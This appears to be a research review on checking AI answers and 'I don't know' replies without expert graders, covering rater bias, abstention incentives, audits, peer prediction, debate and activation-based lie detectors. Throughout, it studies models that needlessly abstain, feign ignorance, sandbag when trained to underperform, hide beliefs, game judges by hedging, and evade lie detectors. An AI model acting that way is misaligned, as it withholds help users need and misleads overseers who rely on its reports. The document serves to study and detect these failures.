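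Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" on low-confidence answers and "I am sure" on high-confidence ones. On those, people judged the answers more accurately, and the gap between readers and models narrowed. But the participants' own exam answers didn't improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had nothing to replace it with, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, against the model's 39% on the same questions. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web. Expressing doubt seems to help users mainly when they can look for an answer elsewhere.

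There is little evidence on whether expertise helps people judge a model's answers. Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better than the rest at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUROC 0.600 against 0.579, a difference that could easily be chance). But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of professional expertise, and none of these experiments had specialists and laypeople judge the same replies.

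### Training with a rater who misses errors

A simple model shows how a rater's ignorance changes what an assistant learns. Suppose a rater compares an answer with "I don't know" and prefers the answer unless they notice that it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right and the rater notices a share d of errors, the rater prefers the answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)d. The rater therefore prefers the answer in more than half of comparisons when p is above 1 − 1/(2d).

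| Share of errors the rater notices (d) | Answering wins when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 50% or less | 0% |

When raters compare an answer with an abstention, they record which is better but not by how much. So even if a rater catches every error, the assistant learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the rater misses half of the errors, the assistant learns always to answer, as it would from a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining. This happens even if raters don't dislike doubt, as long as they prefer an answer that looks right to no answer. That preference is plausible but not well tested, because most of the experiments used hedged answers rather than bare abstentions.

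Raters' dislike of doubt trains the assistant to stop hedging. A rater without pharmacy training who compares "Yes, it is safe" with "Probably yes, though I am not certain" will tend to pick the first. The assistant is penalized for hedging whether the drug is brivudine or the harmless aciclovir, so it does not learn when to be unsure.

### Whether raters can learn to value doubt

Instruction helps raters recognise doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two researchers classified replies as hedged, qualified or assertive. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.498 at first. After they reread the definitions and scored the replies again, it was 1.0 on 359 replies. Rathi and colleagues' crowdworkers, who sorted phrases by strength, reached only 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin on a related measure. But agreement is easier for two researchers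 applying their own definitions, and raters who recognise doubt may not reward it.

Other studies have asked instructed raters to judge directly how replies express doubt. In *MetaFaith* (2025), three graduate students first rated 12 practice examples, then chose which of two sets of replies conveyed a model's confidence more helpfully and reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) used a similar design, but also gave the raters a context for each question, including what the user wanted. Neither study included uninstructed raters, so the results can't show how much the instructions changed raters' preferences. Zhou and colleagues recommend training annotators to notice their bias against doubt, but they didn't test this training.

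The people who handled uncertain answers best had information about which answers were correct. EMBER's annotators had a reference answer, and Marvin's users got feedback after every round. Instructions alone don't provide that information. A rater who has learned to reward doubt but can't tell when it is warranted will reward it in every answer, so the assistant can earn reward by always hedging.

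*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalizes excessive hedging because models could otherwise earn better scores from the judge by hedging systematically. Each caption has an allowance of hedging words, such as "possibly" and "appears", based on its length. Every hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges reduce it to 61% of its original value. The penalty ignores whether the doubt is justified, so in a specialist field it could suppress justified hedges as well as empty ones.

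Instructions could stop a rater from marking down "I don't know" for its tone. But in the shingles case, the rater should rank that reply above "Yes" and below "No", and can know to do so only after finding out that brivudine is dangerous.

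## Experiments on checking an abstention without the expertise

A non-expert grader has to catch both confident wrong answers, such as "Yes, it is safe" to the shingles patient, and an "I don't know" from a model that could have given her the right answer. Raters tend to mark down doubt, but a developer who compensates by rewarding every abstention replaces the first error with the second.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and the grader gives 0.6 points for every "I don't know" to encourage caution. An answer with probability p of being right earns 10p − 9 points on average, so answering scores better than declining only when p is above 96%. A model that is 95% sure of its answers about common drug interactions would therefore score best by declining all of those questions. The model also earns the full bonus if it declines without trying to remember the answer,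 even though Calderon and colleagues found that longer reasoning recovers many facts that a model can't recall immediately.

A model can learn to abstain needlessly even when abstaining earns no bonus. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, with 0 points for "I don't know" and a penalty for wrong answers. With a moderate penalty, the model declined 11% of the test problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and only 1% of the rest. With a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, it declined even problems it had always solved.

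A model that declines a specialist question may have misjudged its own knowledge or given up too early. It may also be feigning ignorance when it could give the answer.

The wording of an abstention is a poor guide to whether it was needed. *Honesty over Accuracy* examines 44 abstentions from its models trained on logic puzzles. Some replies described running out of effort, and others described a contradiction the model couldn't resolve, which looks like a better reason. But the wording was similar whether the abstention had avoided an error or had declined a puzzle that models trained with lower penalties often solved.

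Human judges can easily reward an unnecessary abstention. Shen and colleagues told their judges to prefer "I do not know who wrote Harry Potter" to a bare "I don't know", because the longer reply shows that the model understood the question. This is a sensible way to tell an abstention from a stock refusal, but the preferred reply would clearly be over-abstention, since almost any current assistant can name the author.

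### Planted questions and forced guesses

A grader can mix questions with known answers into the real ones. An expert has to write or check these questions once, and after that anyone can mark the replies against the answer key. Whenever the assistant declines one of them, the grader asks the question again and requires a best guess. If the share of correct guesses is above the correctness threshold, the assistant is declining too much.

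Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, and mixes 200 drug questions with known answers in with the real ones. The assistant answers 120 of them and declines 80. The hospital uses the answer key to count the errors among the 120 answers, then makes the assistant guess on the 80 questions it declined. If 68 of those guesses (85%) are right, the assistant declines too often. If only 28 (35%) are right, its abstentions are justified on average.

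That average can hide unnecessary abstentions. The 80 declined questions might include 20 about common drugs, where the assistant guesses 19 correctly, and 60 about rare drugs, where it guesses 9 correctly. The total is still 28, but the assistant should have answered the 20 questions about common drugs. The grader therefore has to compare the accuracy of the guesses with the threshold separately for each kind of question, which requires more planted questions.

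*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025; not the Pan behind TIAR) uses forced guesses to build a general measure called the Refusal Index. The index is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if declining is unrelated to difficulty.

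One run doesn't reveal these probabilities, only whether the model declined each question and whether its answer or forced guess was right. The researchers therefore assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's reluctance and one for its chance of error, linked by a bell-shaped joint distribution. They then find the correlation that best reproduces the four observed counts. For example, take a model that would get 50 of 100 questions wrong and declines 50:

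| Declined questions it would have got wrong | Refusal Index |
|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 0 |
| 33 of 50 | about 0.46 |
| 35 of 50 | about 0.57 |
| 50 of 50 | 1 |

On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five open models averaged 0.48. In the example, that would mean needlessly declining about 17 of 50 questions.

Across the 16 models studied, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. Claude models scored highest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse than their accuracy would predict. Prompts that asked for more or less caution changed how often a model declined but barely changed its index. A grader who tells an assistant to be more careful should therefore expect it to decline more often without getting better at choosing which questions to decline.

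Accuracy on forced guesses needs careful interpretation when luck alone can produce a right answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems, with and without "Unknown" as a third option. With the option, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option and asked the declined problems again, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

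Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered these problems, but random guessing would get 50% right. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 66% means it knows about a third of them. Answering these problems was better on average than declining them at an error penalty of 1, but worse at a penalty of 3, where answering is the better choice only above 75% accuracy.

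The "Unknown" replies were also not quite abstentions, because "Unknown" is the correct label in these data sets when the stated facts don't settle the matter. The models may have been wrongly claiming that a problem had no solution. This would fit with how they explained their choice of "Unknown" when the researchers asked. In at least 94.6% of cases, their answers cited the problem rather than their own ability. On MedQA's medical exam questions, models given the same option abstained only 0.6 to 2.5% of the time.

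The wording of the second request matters too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test that asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, first without an option to decline and then with one. The researchers used the replies to estimate the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or decline. A grader could compare that figure with the intended threshold. But the second request falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, so some models may have declined because they believed the warning.

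Forced guessing works only if the model tries to answer correctly, and a model that feigns ignorance may not. On four-option questions, a model without the relevant knowledge should still get about a quarter right by chance. A much lower score suggests that it can identify the correct answers and is avoiding them, though a strong misconception could produce the same pattern. The planted questions must also resemble the real ones closely enough that the model treats them alike, so a set about common painkillers would reveal little about how it handles questions on brivudine.

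### An expert audit of a random sample

An audit tests the assistant on the questions people actually ask, rather than on a mix of planted questions that the grader chose. The grader draws a random sample of the assistant's abstentions and pays an expert to check them for faults.

An expert who sees only "I don't know" can supply the right answer but can't tell whether the assistant knew it, so the audit must also make the assistant guess. A single correct guess could be luck, so the hospital might have the assistant try the question ten more times, ask the expert to mark the answers, and count the abstention as faulty if at least nine are right.

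If a share f of all abstentions is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 5% and n at 60, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if an expert audits 60 abstentions and finds no fault, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of its abstentions are faulty.

| Abstentions audited | Faults found | Fault rate is below, at 95% confidence |
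|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | about 10% |
| 60 | 0 | about 5% |
| 60 | 1 | about 8% |
| 93 | 1 | about 5% |
| 299 | 0 | about 1% |

The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of abstentions. Sixty are enough for either 10,000 or 100,000 abstentions, so a busy service can run this check with little effort. The same calculation applies to the answers, but a 5% limit is too loose for drug advice. Showing that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong takes 299 audited answers with no errors.

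A clean audit can still miss a rare kind of question. If 2% of abstentions concern chemotherapy interactions, a sample of 60 has about a 30% chance of containing none of them. The hospital can draw a separate sample from the cancer clinic, but it needs another 60 audits to set the same limit there. The result also holds only for the model that the expert audited, so the hospital has to start the audit again after an update.

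Audits can also shape training if the developer penalises the faults they find. Suppose a needless abstention gains the model 0.1 points and the developer audits 2% of abstentions. If every audit of a needless abstention detects the fault, the penalty must exceed 0.1/0.02, or 5 points, for needless abstention to lower the model's expected score. Large, rare penalties also make the training signal noisy, and the group normalisation that Che and colleagues studied can greatly shrink them.

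### Agreement among repeated answers

Both checks so far depend on answers that an expert has verified. It is much easier to measure how consistently a model answers the same question. If the assistant says "I don't know" but gives the same answer in 19 of 20 attempts when forced to answer, it probably could have answered. A confident answer that changes on every attempt was probably a guess. This check cannot distinguish knowledge from a misconception that the model repeats consistently.

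*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) combines this easily obtained signal with a small number of known answers. Its method, EliCal, leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains an add-on to predict from the question how likely the model is to answer correctly.

1. **Learning from agreement:** For each of about 568,000 questions, the model gives its default answer and 20 further answers. The add-on learns to predict the share of the 20 that agree with the default. This stage needs no answer key.
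2. **Learning from known answers:** For 1,000 questions with known answers, the add-on learns to predict the share of the model's answers that are correct.

The researchers compared EliCal with the agreement score alone and with add-ons that skipped the first stage. These are AUROC figures for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over five question sets like those in training and five new ones:

| Estimate of confidence | Known answers used | Familiar sets | New sets |
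|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | None | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Second stage only | About 568,000 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With 1,000 known answers, EliCal came within about two points of an add-on that had used more than 500 times as many. Once trained, it also takes little compute to run, because it needs only the question, not repeated answers. In the first stage, two sampled answers per question worked as well as 20.

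Misconceptions are easier to see in the results for individual question sets. On 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.55, so the model repeated its wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones. EliCal raised the AUROC to 0.82. A modest number of known answers can therefore correct misplaced confidence on a whole type of question, as long as the sample includes that type.

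That condition is hard to meet for rare drugs. Most of the questions in training and in the new sets came from Wikipedia. EliCal also beat the single-stage method on MMLU's exam questions, even when both used all the known answers. That result is a better sign for medicine and law, though MMLU is multiple-choice. A hospital would still want pharmacists to check several hundred of its own questions, which would need to include cases like brivudine, where the obvious pattern is wrong.

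Ni and colleagues measured how well the estimate predicts correct answers, but they didn't use it to check abstentions. To do that, a grader would look for questions where the estimate is high but the assistant said "I don't know". If the assistant already declines often, the sampled answers in both stages have to come from forced attempts, so this check also relies on the model trying to answer correctly.

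### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction uses other models' replies in place of an answer key. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can verify what they say. It rewards a reply that helps predict what others will say about the same question.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Each round has a source, whose reply earns the score, a target, whose reply is the thing to predict, and a scoring model, which can be much weaker than either. The scoring model gives the target's reply a probability twice, before and after it sees the source's reply. The source earns

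ln(probability after) − ln(probability before)

and the models take turns in the roles.

Suppose the target has correctly told the shingles patient not to combine her drugs, because brivudine stops the body from clearing 5-FU. The scoring model knows no pharmacology and at first gives this reply a probability of 20%. Here are some made-up results for different source replies:

| Source's reply | Probability of the target's reply afterwards | Score |
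|---|---|---|
| "No. Brivudine blocks the breakdown of 5-FU." | 60% | +1.10 |
| "I don't know." | 15% | −0.29 |
| "Yes. They don't interact." | 10% | −0.69 |

The scoring model only has to assign the target's explanation a higher probability after seeing the first reply, which it can do without determining which model is right. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the models and the scoring model share the same background beliefs, honest replies from everyone form an equilibrium, in which no model can raise its expected score by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. When background beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately if there are enough models.

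To test the method in training, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of replies, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the replies directly worked less well.

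A weak scoring model may even be an advantage, because a strong one can often work out the answer alone, so the source's reply changes its prediction less. In the tests, direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times.

But the method depends on the other models' replies. In the training experiment, three of the four models that supplied replies were honest. In another test, with a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, deceptive replies scored higher than honest ones when at least half the models were deceptive. A much smaller scoring model was less vulnerable to this. A misconception shared by most models could also make wrong replies score higher, without any deception. If the target and most other models have the misconception that shingles antivirals are harmless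 with chemotherapy, "Yes" predicts their replies best.

Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 for biology and mathematics, but only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The method seems to work better for reasoning than for recalling facts, and a question about a rare drug may need mostly recall.

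None of these experiments tested abstentions, though in principle the score could help check them. If the target also lacked the fact and replied "I don't know", the same reply from the source might raise the probability of the target's reply from 10% to 40% and earn 1.39 points. A model that feigned ignorance among well-informed models would lose points, but so would a weaker model that really didn't know the answer. The comparison is therefore fair only among models with similar knowledge.

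### Debate and other help for the grader

The grader can also get help judging a particular answer. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer. Consultancy resembles the patient's situation, since she reads only one assistant's case.

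Whether debate helped in early experiments depended on what the judge could see. Debate beat consultancy in 2023 when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, according to the review in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in that setting. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that they also found judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. When the debaters had no hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found no consistent gain over a judge answering alone.

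Two studies from 2026 looked at that harder case. Carro and colleagues used 507 judgments that non-experts made about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
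| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, several judges with a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate did improve the judges' accuracy, but the starting point was low because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so a single judge did only slightly better than chance after a debate. Even 65% accuracy is far too low for drug advice.

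AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, and adding more AI judges didn't help significantly. When groups of similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. Earlier results were more favorable to AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models playing the part of particular people judged disputed factual claims better than human judges, who were right 70.1% of the time. Without such a role, GPT-4o did about as well as the humans.

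Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate closer to grading. One model answers a programming or visual logic problem, a critic model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. Neither the first model nor the critic has to defend a position it considers false. Adding the critic improved on consultancy in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with almost no increase in how often they rejected right ones.

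In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. In all the pairs, one critique helped nearly as much as a longer debate. So a grader may need only one independent critic, but should first confirm on questions with known answers that the critic is better than the judge.

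Programming suits this method because a critic can offer an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can test it. A patient can't test a claim about 5-FU, but a critic could point her to the German regulator's warning about brivudine, which she can read without knowing pharmacology. The critic then helps by finding a source that settles the question, much as the early debaters quoted from the hidden text.

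Debate is less suited to checking "I don't know". A second model can propose and defend an answer to the declined question, which may get the patient what she needs, but this shows only that the second model knew the answer, not whether the first one did. The experiments tested how well judges assess answers and did not include abstentions.

### Reading the model's activations

All these checks rely on what models write. A model that feigns ignorance may also guess badly on purpose when asked to guess, so researchers have looked for the missing answer in its activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method called the concealed information test, in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among several false ones and looks for a stronger response to the true one.

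Dingeto's version gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its activations at the end of each option. He takes questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and averages the difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones. This gives a direction that marks an option as recognised. On a new question, the model appears to recognise the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction. As few as ten questions with known answers were enough to find a useful direction.

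He then tested models that gave wrong answers on purpose. With four options, chance is 25%.

| Model | Right option recovered on hidden answers | On questions the model didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to deceive | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to underperform | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, answers locked behind a password | 93% | about 30% |

When the researcher instead used unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, recovery on the affected questions fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. The test can therefore distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge, which a grader must do to recognise feigned ignorance. It can't show whether absent knowledge was removed or never learned.

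The separation is much clearer for groups of questions than for single replies. On single replies from the model trained to underperform, Dingeto's detector distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's visible behaviour. The models also chose wrong options on questions they could answer, rather than saying "I don't know", though the test should apply to both.

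The grader needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial assistants unless the developer cooperates. The detector also needs a copy of the model from before any training that made it hide things. Someone also has to list the possible answers. For the shingles patient, another model could list several possible effects of combining the drugs, and the grader wouldn't need to know which is right. The test reveals what a model takes to be true, so it doesn't catch honest mistakes. If the assistant wrongly believes that the drugs don't interact, the test will show that it recognises "no interaction". Dingeto also found that the test fails on a model trained to evade it.

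*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives more reason for caution. It tested four lie detectors. One is a language model that reads the suspect model's reasoning as well as its reply. Two are probes on the suspect model's activations, one of which is applied while the model answers "did you lie?". The last asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for unusual patterns in the probabilities of its answers.

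The researchers first told 31 models to lie about trivia they knew. They then trained 13 models to hide something and checked their reasoning for signs that they knew it. One kind of model hides its belief that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French. When asked whether the user is male or female, it feigns ignorance by saying that it has no information, even though its reasoning states the answer.

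The results below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on ordinary replies | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so this figure overstates the detector's performance. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may be useful alongside other evidence.

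A balanced accuracy of 0.65 is of little use for judging single abstentions. A detector with that score might catch 40% of lies and wrongly flag 10% of honest replies. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 abstentions were feigned, it would flag 20 of them and 95 honest ones. The flags could still help an expert decide where to look first, since 17% of the flagged abstentions would be feigned, compared with 5% overall.

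Dingeto's test looks far more successful on trained models partly because he used a different measure. His 85% is the share of questions on which the test picked the right option when he already knew that the model was hiding an answer. On the harder task of telling hidden answers from unknown ones, his AUROC of 0.72 is close to the 0.75 that both of Cooney and colleagues' probes reached on their trained models. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ.

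### What each check needs and catches

| Check | What it needs | Confident wrong answers | Needless "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted questions and forced guesses | Expert-checked questions that resemble the real ones | Measures how common they are | Measures how common they are, if the model guesses honestly |
| Expert audit | A random sample, forced guesses and an expert's time | Sets an upper limit on how common they are | Sets an upper limit, if the model guesses honestly |
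| Repeated answers with EliCal | Many sampled answers and about 1,000 known ones | Flags answers that vary; catches repeated errors only if the known answers cover that kind of question | Could flag declined questions with high estimated confidence; untested |
| Peer prediction | Several models with similar knowledge and a small scoring model | Catches them if most of the other models are right | Untested |
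| Debate or a critic | A critic better than the judge, and claims the judge can check | Catches some | Can supply the missing answer, but can't show that the first model knew it |
| Reading activations | The model's internals, a list of possible answers and a few known ones | Catches deliberate ones, not honest mistakes | Can reveal hidden knowledge in models not trained to evade the test |
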